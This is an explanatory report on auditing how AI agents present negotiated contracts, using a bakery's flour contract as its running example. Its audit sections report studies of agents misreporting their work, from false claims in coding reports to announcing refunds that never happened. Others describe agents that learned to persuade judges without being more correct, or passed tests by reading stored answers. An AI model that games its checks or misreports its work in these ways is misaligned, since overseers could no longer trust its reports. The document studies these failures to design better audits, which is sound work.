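Cryptocurrency users have faced this problem for years. Many keep their secret key on a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen that signs transactions. The device is meant to protect the owner even if an attacker controls the computer it is connected to. But a transaction that runs a program on a blockchain often reaches the device as a long string of code. If the device can't translate the code, the owner sees only the code or its hash and has to approve the transaction on trust, which is known as blind signing.

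On 21 February 2025, thieves used this weakness to take about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed approval from several people, who reviewed transactions on a website run by a company called Safe. The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the website's code.

The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. The website sent different data to their hardware wallets, and the signers approved it without recognising the change. That data replaced the program controlling Bybit's wallet with one the attackers had written, which let them empty the wallet. Investigators working for Bybit found that someone had restored the website's original code about two minutes after the fraudulent transaction.

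Every signature was genuine, so the blockchain carried out the transaction. Requiring several signers didn't help much because they all relied on the same website to show them what they were approving. A company that requires two managers to approve each contract has the same weakness if both read the text on one system. It would be safer if one of them read the contract in a separate program that renders it from the agreement record.

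The hardware wallets received the real transaction, and the theft didn't require breaking into them. They failed as trusted displays because people couldn't easily understand what they showed. When a secure screen is full of unreadable code, its user has to rely on the readable but less secure screen beside it.

### Clear signing and who writes the descriptions

Clear signing is meant to fix this by having the wallet display a transaction in ordinary words. The main standard on the Ethereum blockchain is ERC-7730, which the hardware wallet maker Ledger proposed in 2024. A description file specifies which program it applies to, what to call each action, and how to display each value. The wallet can then show "Send 500 USDC" and the recipient instead of a string of code.

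A similar file for a supply contract might contain:

```
applies to      supply contract template, version 3
action          "Approve a supply contract"
price           show in dollars per kg
price increase  show as a percentage of the price then in force
notice date     show the month as a word
```

The team that wrote the blockchain program usually writes its description too, since the team knows what the values mean. The team submits the description file to a public registry for review. Ledger started the registry and its staff checked submissions, but each wallet maker still has to decide whose descriptions to trust.

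Whoever writes a description has a lot of influence, because the standard allows a file to leave fields off the screen. This is useful for technical details, but it would also let someone omit a fee. In the flour contract, it would be like letting the mill decide which terms the bakery's owner sees. Reviewers therefore need a rule for what a description may omit, such as a sum of money above which a term counts as material and must be shown.

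A description also explains only the instructions a person sends to a program. It doesn't prove that the program will do what those instructions suggest, so a wallet could accurately show a request to "Deposit" money into a program that steals deposits. Someone still has to check the program, just as someone has to check that the mill's invoicing code follows the contract.

Clear signing might have stopped the Bybit theft, but only if the wallet refused transactions it couldn't describe. A good description of Safe's transactions would have shown that this one let an unfamiliar program act with full control of the wallet, which no routine transfer needs to do. The description couldn't have explained what the attackers' program did, because no reviewer would have approved a description of that program. Refusal is the safest response in such cases, and a trusted surface for contracts should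 likewise refuse to collect approval if the agreement contains a term for which it has no template.

### How far the comparison with contracts goes

Contracts are less attractive to thieves than cryptocurrency, because a bakery can contest a wrong bill, whereas a stolen cryptocurrency payment is usually final. But a bakery that has approved the wrong notice date may not find out for a year, while Bybit discovered its loss almost immediately.

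Contracts are also harder to describe than cryptocurrency transfers. A transfer may have only a recipient, an amount and a fee, while a supply agreement can have dozens of terms. A description file only formats each field separately, so the trusted surface would still have to calculate any cost that depends on several terms.

If thousands of bakeries buy flour using the same contract template, independent lawyers can check one set of descriptions for all of them. A bakery with a heavily negotiated contract can't share the cost of that check, so its owner should expect to pay for a separate review or read the full text.

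The hardware wallet's main advantage is that it is a separate device. AP2 allows the trusted surface to be part of the shopping agent's own app, so an intruder who takes over the phone may control both the surface and the agent. That risk is probably acceptable for a $40 purchase. Before signing for a year's supply of flour, the owner could open the agreement record in a second app from another provider, check that its hash matches the one awaiting approval, and compare how the two apps display the terms.

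## Testing whether readers understand what they approve

Checking the terms in a second app can confirm that the bakery's owner is looking at the right contract, but not that the owner understands it. Even though the 100-word rendering is accurate, an owner used to ordering 500 kg might read it and still count a shortfall from 500 kg instead of 400. If they bought 100 kg in a month, they would expect a bill of $270 instead of the correct $225. Comparing documents can't reveal this kind of mistake, so someone has to ask people what they think they have agreed to.

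### How little people read

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. People spent 51 seconds on them on average, and 93% agreed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and to take a first-born child as payment. Almost all participants (98%) missed these clauses. Those who refused the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed.

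Ordinary shoppers read even less. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) describes a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, who tracked the browsing of more than 90,000 American households. Only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement.

### Why people who do read get terms wrong

Some of the difficulty comes from how lawyers write. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson compared contracts with other kinds of writing, about 10 million words in all. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, contracts contained far more rare jargon, passive verbs, odd capitalization and centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt one statement with another. For example, a lawyer might write the flour contract's late charge like this:

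> The bakery shall, on any payment that, having fallen due, remains unpaid for more than 14 days, pay 1.5% a month.

In an experiment with 108 people, excerpts with these features were harder to understand and remember, even for experienced readers. Centre-embedded clauses reduced recall the most. A rendering can avoid them without losing accuracy, as in "Payments more than 14 days late cost an extra 1.5% a month."

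The order of the terms can mislead people too. In *Read but Not Understood?*, Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026) asked 2,440 American homeowners whether a typical insurance policy would cover various losses. A randomly chosen group also saw the relevant excerpt from the most common policy. The excerpt made people more accurate in three of seven cases, but in another three it made them less accurate, by about 18 to 33 percentage points.

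One of those cases was a fire started by an earthquake. The excerpt excludes earthquake damage, then restores cover for fire in its last line. Of the people who didn't have the text, 62% correctly thought the policy would cover the fire, compared with 37% of those who did. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that people read until they find an apparent answer, then stop or skim. The researchers misread a clause about a collapsed deck in the same way until an AI model pointed out a condition further down. Homeowners who saw that clause were right less often than those who didn't (20% compared with 39%), but more of them felt confident (57% compared with 32%).

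The 100-word rendering of the flour contract has a similar weakness. Its first sentence gives 31 December 2027 as the end date, but the renewal doesn't appear until three sentences later.

### Whether simpler text and AI summaries help

In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested recommended formats for privacy notices, along with short boxes warning of the least expected practices. None of the techniques informed people better or changed their behaviour, according to the study's conclusion as quoted in a law firm's post (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, 2016). The researchers had expected this result and, to avoid suspicion, sent colleagues a draft of the paper before collecting any data (University of Chicago Law School, *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*).

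AI summaries have had mixed results. In *TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2025), 20 people read real terms of service with and without a tool that put a one-sentence AI summary beside each passage. They found the terms much easier to read with the tool, but on average they answered 2.00 of six comprehension questions correctly with it and 2.15 without it. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Huang and colleagues suggest that the amount of text still overwhelmed readers. In one social network's terms, the tool marked 172 of 759 passages as relevant to the reader.

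Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports more encouraging results from a much larger experiment. In it, 4,563 people read either original or AI-simplified texts from six fields, including law. The paper concludes that simplification can make complex information easier to understand, and the results held whether or not people could look back at the text while answering questions. Perhaps AI is better at explaining a passage than at helping people find the right one among hundreds.

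Some evidence suggests that summaries change choices. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) reports that people using an AI assistant understood privacy policies better and were less likely to accept practices that conflicted with their stated preferences. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025), based on interviews and tests with 22 people, reports that users were more aware of privacy but had trouble deciding whether to trust the tool being tested. Neither study asked readers to work out a bill.

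Understanding a policy may not affect whether people consent to it. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's app, then gave them a six-question quiz with a pass mark of five. Of the parents who saw plain text, 17.4% passed, compared with 41.7% of those who also saw a slide recap, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable. In the three groups where parents could consent regardless of their score, 97.3% of those who failed consented, as did 96.9% of those who passed. The parents who failed had seen the correct answers before deciding, so some may have understood more by then than their scores suggest.

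In the other three groups, parents who failed had to review the material and try again, and couldn't consent if they failed twice. Two-thirds of them improved their scores, but 84 of the 151 parents in these groups never passed. A compulsory quiz would prevent many uninformed approvals, but it would also stop many people from making any agreement.

### Why people wave requests through

People who are asked for approval repeatedly tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, originally asked before running each command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove users are careless.

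A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to Hyrax, a developer website that summarized Anthropic's data, people blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some users turn off the requests altogether. Of 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

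Past approvals are therefore a poor guide to what a principal wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. If the bakery's owner has approved ten flour orders in a row, the agent shouldn't treat this as permission to place larger ones.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated requests. Its answer is Plan Mode, in which Claude Code shows everything it intends to do before it starts. The user can edit the plan or approve it as a whole, and can still step in later. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that users read the plans, although some may prefer a different approach.

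For the flour contract, the mandate serves as the plan, so the owner doesn't have to approve every counteroffer. But the owner still needs to approve the final terms, because the mill may propose a renewal that nobody considered when the owner set the mandate.

Software can take over some of the checking. In the test Hyrax describes, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. However, deleting a company's files is bad for almost anyone, while a renewal may suit one bakery and ruin another, so the owner still has to set the rule about renewals that the software applies.

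The content of the request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the approval screen showed | Bad actions approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| short description | 55.0% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| exact details of the action | 43.3% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
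| details, instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last gain, from moving from a log to a stated consequence, could be due to chance. The results still favour putting the owner's original instructions next to the contract's terms, so that "no long commitments" appears beside the renewal.

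### Which agreements a person should see

An owner who has to approve every bag of flour will soon stop reading. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Software blocks some, allows others and sends the rest to a person. The bakery could sort agreements the same way:

| Proposed agreement | Worst case | Decision |
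|---|---|---|
| one extra 50 kg delivery at $0.90 per kg | $45 | the agent buys it under the mandate |
| the flour contract | price rises, and at least $2,160 for an unwanted second year | the owner reads the rendering and decides |
| any contract with automatic renewal, if the owner has ruled this out | not needed | fixed code refuses it |

Small purchases also need a combined limit, since forty deliveries at $45 would cost $1,800. The agent can have more freedom with orders that the bakery can cancel for free.

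People may avoid making firm rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". When the agent later asked about actions outside its assigned task, they approved 66.8% of them. A separate group of 34, who had no rules and decided on every action, approved 40.3%.

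Some of these actions were harmless, such as phoning an airport, and Yan didn't assign all participants to groups at random. Still, a mandate full of "ask me" rules gives little protection if the owner approves most requests. An owner who never wants automatic renewal should set a firm rule against it.

### Testing the flour contract on readers

A company that writes a rendering can test it in four steps:

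1. Write questions about what the contract will make the reader do or pay.
2. Give typical readers the rendering and nothing else. Ask them to answer and to rate how sure they are.
3. Score the answers against the formal contract.
4. Rewrite the sentences behind common mistakes and test the new version on different people.

For the flour contract, typical readers would be owners of small food businesses. The questions shouldn't reveal the answers, as "When does the renewal notice have to arrive?" would. Someone who relied on the agent's report of "500 kg of flour a month at $0.90, for one year" would probably get all three of these wrong:

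| Question | Correct answer | Likely answer from the report |
|---|---|---|
| You want no flour in 2028. What is the last day to cancel, if you need to? | 1 November 2027 | no need to cancel |
| You buy only 100 kg in March 2027. How much do you owe for the month? | $225 | $90 |
| What is the highest price per kg the mill can charge in 2027? | about $1.04 | $0.90 |

The third question has to specify a year because the record doesn't set the price after a renewal. A question reveals a gap in the agreement if the formal contract doesn't contain the answer to it.

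A small test can find common misunderstandings. If one reader in five would make a certain mistake, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten readers will make it. Measuring what share of people understand a rendering takes a larger group. If 16 of 20 readers answer correctly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

Asking readers whether the text was clear is no substitute for testing whether they understood it. In one group studied by Ma and colleagues, about 87% said they understood the privacy terms, but only 35% ever passed the quiz. Satisfaction is no better a guide, since participants in Project Deal rated better and worse deals as equally fair.

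The 100-word version contains what readers need for all three answers, but they have to calculate two of them. They also have to read far enough. Parents who saw the plain privacy policy spent a median of ten seconds on it, long enough for about 45 words at an ordinary reading speed. The first 45 words of the flour rendering don't reach the renewal. A revised version could open like this:

> Unless you or the mill gives notice by 1 November 2027, this contract continues through 2028 and costs you at least $2,160 that year, even if you buy nothing. The price starts at $0.90 per kg and could reach about $1.04 by October 2027. If you buy only 100 kg in a month, you pay at least $225.

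This puts the most expensive term first and answers all three questions directly, so the next test should also include questions it doesn't answer, such as the cost of a month in which 300 kg is bought. Layered layouts need testing too, because the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) lists expandable summaries among the techniques with little or no supporting evidence. It lists simpler language among those with mixed evidence.

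The supplier of a widely used template can pay for such tests once. For a single negotiated contract, checking the owner's own understanding is more practical. In the field experiment reported in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), staff spent three to five minutes explaining a loan, asked the client to explain it back, and corrected any mistakes before the client signed. An approval screen could similarly include one question about the most expensive term. Language models can answer such questions much more cheaply than people, but a model's correct answer doesn't show that a baker would answer correctly.

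### If nobody reads

The reading experiments mostly tested long documents, so they are limited evidence that most people will ignore even an excellent short rendering. NameDrop's users spent an average of 51 seconds on its terms, about twice the time it takes to read 100 words. A bakery owner about to spend $5,400 also has more reason to read than someone joining a social network.

A few careful readers may not protect everyone else, despite the common argument that sellers won't want to lose those readers. At the rate Bakos and colleagues found, only one or two of a thousand bakeries would open the mill's standard contract, and the mill could easily do without two customers. Those readers would have to warn the others to make a difference. If the bakery's agent negotiated its contract individually, no other customer has seen the same terms.

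Advisers are more useful. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that clear terms help even people who never read them, because lawyers, insurance agents and regulators can spot unfair terms and challenge a company that misapplies its terms. Volunteers at the ToS;DR project summarize terms of service for the public. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025), people rated these summaries as fairly understandable, but the ratings don't show that people understood the summaries correctly. Advisers also make mistakes, as the insurance experts did with the deck clause, and a regulator is unlikely to look at one bakery's flour contract before November.

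Another AI agent could read the contract at little cost. Arbel finds in *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* that AI readers sometimes give consumers wrong information but can serve far more people than lawyers can. The bakery could have a second agent, from a different provider, look for terms that the first one left out. The owner would still have to notice its warning about the renewal, so the second agent should interrupt them only for terms that involve more than the sum set in the mandate.

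## Auditing renderings against the agreements

A second agent that warns the bakery about a missing renewal has, in effect, audited one contract. A company whose agents close 1,000 deals a month needs someone to audit them systematically. The auditor needs the agreement records, the exact text that each principal saw and, where possible, the transcripts. The auditor mainly checks whether each rendering is faithful to its record. The transcripts also help the auditor check whether the record contains everything the agents agreed.

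The less demanding checks can run on every agreement and the more demanding ones on a sample. Researchers have tried several of these checks on computer programs, statutes and reports about coding work. None of those studies audited renderings of contracts that agents had negotiated for real customers, so the combined procedure below is a proposal.

### Matching numbers, dates and parties

The simplest check is a program that lists every number, date and name in the rendering and looks for each one in the record. It would catch a notice date of 1 September where the record has 1 November.

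The program has to check the report against the record and the record against the report. The first check finds no mismatch, because every figure in the agent's report, "500 kg of flour a month at $0.90, for one year", matches the record. The second finds seven values missing from the report: 5%, 12 months, 1 November, 400 kg, half price, 1.5% and 14 days. Any summary will omit some values, so the program should raise an alarm only when a missing value belongs to a material term.

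The program should compare each value together with its unit and the term it belongs to, because a check of the number alone would accept "up to 5% a year" for containing the right 5%. It also has to recalculate figures that don't appear in the record, such as the $5,818.67 maximum.

Simple rules can raise false alarms too. Liu used fixed rules to find leaked price limits in agents' messages, but one rule also flagged agents for repeating the other side's offer when it happened to equal the limit. Correcting this error and two similar ones raised some models' success rates by up to 5.9 percentage points. An auditor should read a sample of the alarms before reporting the total.

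### Mapping each clause to a sentence

The next check matches every clause in the record with the sentence that conveys it, and every sentence with the clause that supports it. Unmatched clauses may have been left out of the rendering, and unmatched sentences may have been made up. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) uses a similar two-way comparison for statements about computer programs, instead of simply asking a model whether two versions are equivalent.

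If templates produced the rendering, its sentences are already linked to the agreement's clauses, but if a language model wrote it, a person or another model has to match them. Requiring a reference for every alleged error helps. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) numbered the sentences of a source text and made a model cite one for each error it alleged, which reduced false alarms by about 14%.

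Pairing doesn't catch a softened duty, since "the bakery may buy 400 kg a month" still pairs neatly with the minimum purchase.

### Translating the rendering back

A round-trip check can catch this kind of error. Someone translates the rendering back into formal terms, and a logic solver compares the result with the record. Testing whether the two are identical would fail almost every summary, since a summary contains less than the contract. It is more useful to test soundness and completeness separately:

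```
unsound      if  record AND NOT statement   is possible
incomplete   if  rendering AND NOT term     is possible
```

A "statement" is one claim in the rendering, and a "term" is one material term in the record. Suppose the rendering includes the statement "up to 5% a year". The solver searches for a situation that the record allows but the statement rules out. It finds one on 1 July 2027, when the record allows a price of about $0.992 but the rendering allows at most $0.945. The auditor can check this date and these two prices more easily than a bare verdict of "inconsistent".

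Translation is the weak step. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested round-trip translation on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver compared the two logical versions. The two versions matched for only 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. A procedure that found and repaired the faulty translation raised this to 79% to 95%.

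A translation could pass the check and still be inaccurate. A separate language-comparison model found signs of changed meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed, compared with 29% of those that failed. One of the researchers also judged 25 translations by hand, without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that passed had a detail wrong, as did three of the 11 that failed, so the other eight failures were false alarms. The hand-checked sample is small, but it suggests that a failure is a reason to read the contract rather than proof that something is wrong with it.

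The rules that nobody could repair often had exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on another value. An exception to the shortfall charge for months when the mill can't deliver would carry the same risk.

A round trip also misses an error that both translations into logic share, such as a condition that both leave out. This is less of a problem in an audit, because the record is already formal and only the rendering needs translating. If the rendering omits the renewal, a careful translation will omit it too, and the solver will detect the difference from the record. The audit can still miss the omission if the translator knows about the renewal and adds it to the translation.

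Whoever translates the rendering should therefore not see the record. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested blind translation in the opposite direction. One model translated formal statements into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compared the English with the requirement. When the first model could see the requirement, the share of faulty statements that the second model caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

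Blind translation scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher overall than showing one equally well-briefed model both texts at once. The score averages the share of faulty statements caught and the share of correct ones accepted, and most of the gain came from the second. The blind method caught fewer faults in three of the four formal languages, with the largest drop from 95.9% to 88.4%. In a related test, the strongest judge gained almost nothing from the extra step. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a round trip did much worse than direct comparison. The case for round trips is strongest when a solver makes the final comparison, since models often output logical results that a solver doesn't support.

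### Running scenarios

In a scenario test, software runs the formal contract on an event to calculate the result. A person or model who has only the rendering works out the result for the same event, and the auditor compares the two answers.

| Event | Formal contract | Agent's one-line report |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery buys 100 kg in March 2027 | $225 | $90 |
| The mill makes full increases in April and July, and the bakery buys 500 kg in August | $496.13 | $450 |
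| Notice arrives on 2 November 2027, and the bakery buys nothing in 2028 | at least $2,160 | nothing |
| The bakery pays a $450 bill 20 days late | a charge of up to $6.75 | no charge |

The last event also shows that the record doesn't specify whether part of a month counts as a full month for the late charge.

The best events to test are those just on either side of a limit, such as 399 kg and 400 kg, or 1 November and 2 November. Software can generate thousands more at random by varying the purchases, price increases and payment dates. Testing with events is also the best of these checks for combined effects, since a single event can involve the renewal, the price and the minimum purchase.

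This test measures whether a text contains enough to work out the answer, while testing with bakery owners measures whether people understand it. The person or model answering must be free to reply that the text doesn't specify, but language models are poor at recognising when it doesn't. When Wang and colleagues asked five models directly about clauses from confidentiality agreements, the models wrongly treated a point the text left open as supported in 12% to 30% of all the questions. A model given only the one-line report might guess that a supply contract has a minimum purchase, which would hide the fact that the report left it out. Requiring the model to quote the words it relied on reduces this risk, because code can confirm that those words are in the rendering.

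Scenarios miss events that nobody tests and terms that don't affect money or dates, such as permission to share the bakery's order data. They also can't show that the formal contract itself is wrong.

### Comparing renderings from both sides

In the last check, the bakery's agent and the mill's agent each write a rendering from the same record, without seeing the other's. Software then lists the differences for a person to settle. The parties' opposing interests help because the mill benefits from the minimum purchase, so its agent has a reason to state that duty firmly even if the bakery's agent understates it.

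Two matching renderings can still share a mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging the same claims. The chance that both accept a false claim is:

```
both wrong = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))
```

Here p1 and p2 are the two models' error rates on false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models would be wrong on 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, and on 5% if their errors overlapped as much as possible.

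Choosing models from different families did little to reduce joint mistakes. On one measure, based on the models' internal states, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but joint mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another measure, joint mistakes rose slightly. An auditor would usually gain more from a more accurate second model than from one with a different maker.

Paired renderings are the least tested of these checks, and they need both companies' cooperation. The two agents should exchange only their descriptions of the contract, because the bakery may not want the mill to read the rest, such as its plan to close every August.

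### How accurate language models are as judges

Comparing meanings across thousands of agreements is too much work for people, so most auditors will use a language model as a judge. In *DocScope* (2026), a test on long documents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched human verdicts on factual consistency about 91% of the time. The annotators' own majority agreement rate was about 92%, so a judge had little room to do better. Each question cost between 1.6 and 3.2 cents.

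Other tests give lower figures. Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, scored three judges by averaging the share of faulty items they flagged and the share of correct items they passed, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 78% to 80% with the source text and 57% to 59% without it, and paying 10 to 17 times more for a judge didn't close the gap. The bakery agent's report reads well, so a judge that sees only the report has little chance of finding fault with it.

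However, a judge may not need the whole contract. In the same study, 98% of the errors found with the full text could still be found using only the most relevant 11% of the source. For a contract, the selection would also have to include the definitions a clause depends on.

An agent shouldn't rewrite its report to satisfy a judge that hasn't read the agreement record, because the judge's advice can make the report worse. In one of these experiments, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, and the share of instructions it followed fell from 84% to 70%. When the system was simply asked to revise, the share rose to 87%.

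The closest evidence on agents' reports about their own work comes from Yang and colleagues, who found false or unsupported claims in over a third of coding agents' reports. They built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra each report, the log of the work behind it, and their list of the ways such reports go wrong. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

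| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Simple question | 59.7% | 78.8% |

The test covered 2,356 claims. It didn't isolate the effect of the list, but the result supports giving a judge specific errors to look for, such as the eight kinds of gap in a rendering. One of the detector's false alarms concerned a file that a routine installation would normally create. The detector raised it because the log had no separate confirmation that the file existed.

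The detector's alarms would be less reliable where false claims are rare. The published percentages imply that about one in five claims in the test was unfaithful. If only one in 100 were, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only 28% of its alarms would be correct, and someone would have to read through the false ones too. The detector also checks only what a report claims, so it could pass the bakery agent's report despite the missing terms.

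A confident tone can mislead an AI judge. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that announced a refund or booking change that hadn't happened. Five AI judges tried to detect these false reports, and none scored above 0.65 with any of the instructions tried, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to believe messages that ended with phrases such as "successfully updated". A simple statistical program trained on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Current models may do better than the judges tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, an auditor could train a similar program with little computing power and use it to decide which reports to read first.

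### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding more judges is an obvious remedy, but it helps less than the number of votes suggests. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges chose the better of two answers, and the researchers calculated how many independent judges a panel was worth:

```
independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

Five small open models, each judging under two sets of instructions, made up a panel of ten. Their average error correlation (r) was about 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

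*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found little benefit from mixing developers among the leading models, where the average error correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Adding weaker open models to the leading ones made the panel's errors more independent, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three-model panel's (91.5% compared with 93.3%). A solver or a number-matching program is likely to be a better second check, because it doesn't fail in the same way as a language model.

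Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to expose some of a judge's errors with little effort and without knowing the right answers. The auditor asks separately about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "the contract renews if nobody gives notice" and "the contract ends if nobody gives notice". A judge that accepts both is wrong about one of them. The method can't detect a judge that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

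### Reports written to please the judge

If a provider trains its agent to score well with a judge, the agent may become better at persuading the judge than at reporting accurately. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on school mathematics, using their own verdicts as the reward and limiting how much they could reason. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Even when three judges from different model families had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

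Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking worked much better. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. The experiment used small models on problems with a single correct answer, which is very different from judging a contract summary. But the result supports calculating the $225 from the formal contract before anyone looks at the figure in the rendering.

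Agents can also exploit the scoring formula. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a training reward that rose with the number of supported claims, so a model could increase its reward by adding true but irrelevant claims. The soundness ratio has the same weakness. A report with one false statement out of four scores 75%, and adding 16 true remarks about the mill's address and opening hours raises the score to 95%. An auditor should therefore report the number of false statements about material terms as well as the ratio.

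*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports field evidence from systems that rewrite their own instructions, mostly for contract and compliance review. In one case, agents passed every test by reading stored answers, though their true pass rate was 68%. In another, the software replaced a judge's scoring guide with a meaningless placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so a fallback filled in the middle score everywhere, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

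Wahi's main rule is that a failed mechanical check always overrides a model's approval. If code finds the wrong notice date in a rendering, the rendering fails even if a model judge approved it. Wahi also plants cases that a system can't pass without cheating. For example, an auditor could put a deliberately wrong March bill of $231 in the answer key, and any checker that returned $231 would almost certainly have read the key. Wahi's report is one practitioner's account of test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

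### How many agreements to check

Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than 1% of its renderings contain a material error. The auditor draws agreements at random and examines each one. If exactly 1% were faulty, each draw would have a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance of drawing n sound ones in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The auditor wants enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

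```
0.99^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07,  so 299 cases
```

If the auditor finds no errors in 299 cases, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a company with an error rate of 1% or more would get this result at most 5% of the time. Each month, a company that makes 1,000 deals could still have almost ten bad renderings. If the auditor finds even one error, the 299 cases do not support the 1% bound. An auditor who wants to allow for one error needs 473 cases and has to choose that plan before starting.

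The calculation assumes that the checker misses nothing. To test this, the auditor can use seeded errors, which are mistakes put into copies of renderings on purpose. If the checker catches 80% of them, a 1% error rate will produce a visible error in only 0.8% of cases:

```
(1 − 0.01 × 0.80)^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.992) = 372.97,  so 373 cases
```

| Share of errors the checker catches | Clean cases needed |
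|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 90% | 332 |
| 80% | 373 |
| 50% | 598 |

An average catch rate can overstate how well a checker catches the errors that actually occur. Suppose the auditor seeds 30 wrong numbers and 20 omissions, and the checker catches all the wrong numbers but only half the omissions. Its average catch rate is 80% (40 of 50). But if nearly all the real errors are omissions, the most common fault in legal summaries, the relevant rate is 50% and the audit needs 598 cases. The auditor should measure the catch rate separately for each kind of error and use the lowest plausible figure.

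Fifty seeded errors are also a small sample. Even with 40 of them caught, the checker's true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 66%, in which case the audit would require 453 cases. Real errors may be subtler than seeded ones, so even a carefully measured catch rate is probably too high.

The test set should include harmless changes, such as "no later than 1 November" for "by 1 November". A third of the pairs in claimcheck's test set are rewrites that preserve the meaning, so a judge can't score well just by detecting edits. All altered copies must stay out of the system that principals use.

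A model can do the judging cheaply. At DocScope's prices, asking it 20 questions about each of 373 agreements would cost between $120 and $240, while a person who spent 15 minutes on each would need about 93 hours. People still have to examine the alarms, and their time will probably be the main expense.

### Which agreements to check

A purely random sample gives every agreement the same chance of being checked, which is a poor use of effort if a few agreements carry most of the risk. If a company has 10,000 agreements and 100 of them are worth far more than the rest, a random sample of 299 would include about three of those 100. If 20 of the 100 had faulty renderings, the sample would more likely than not miss all 20.

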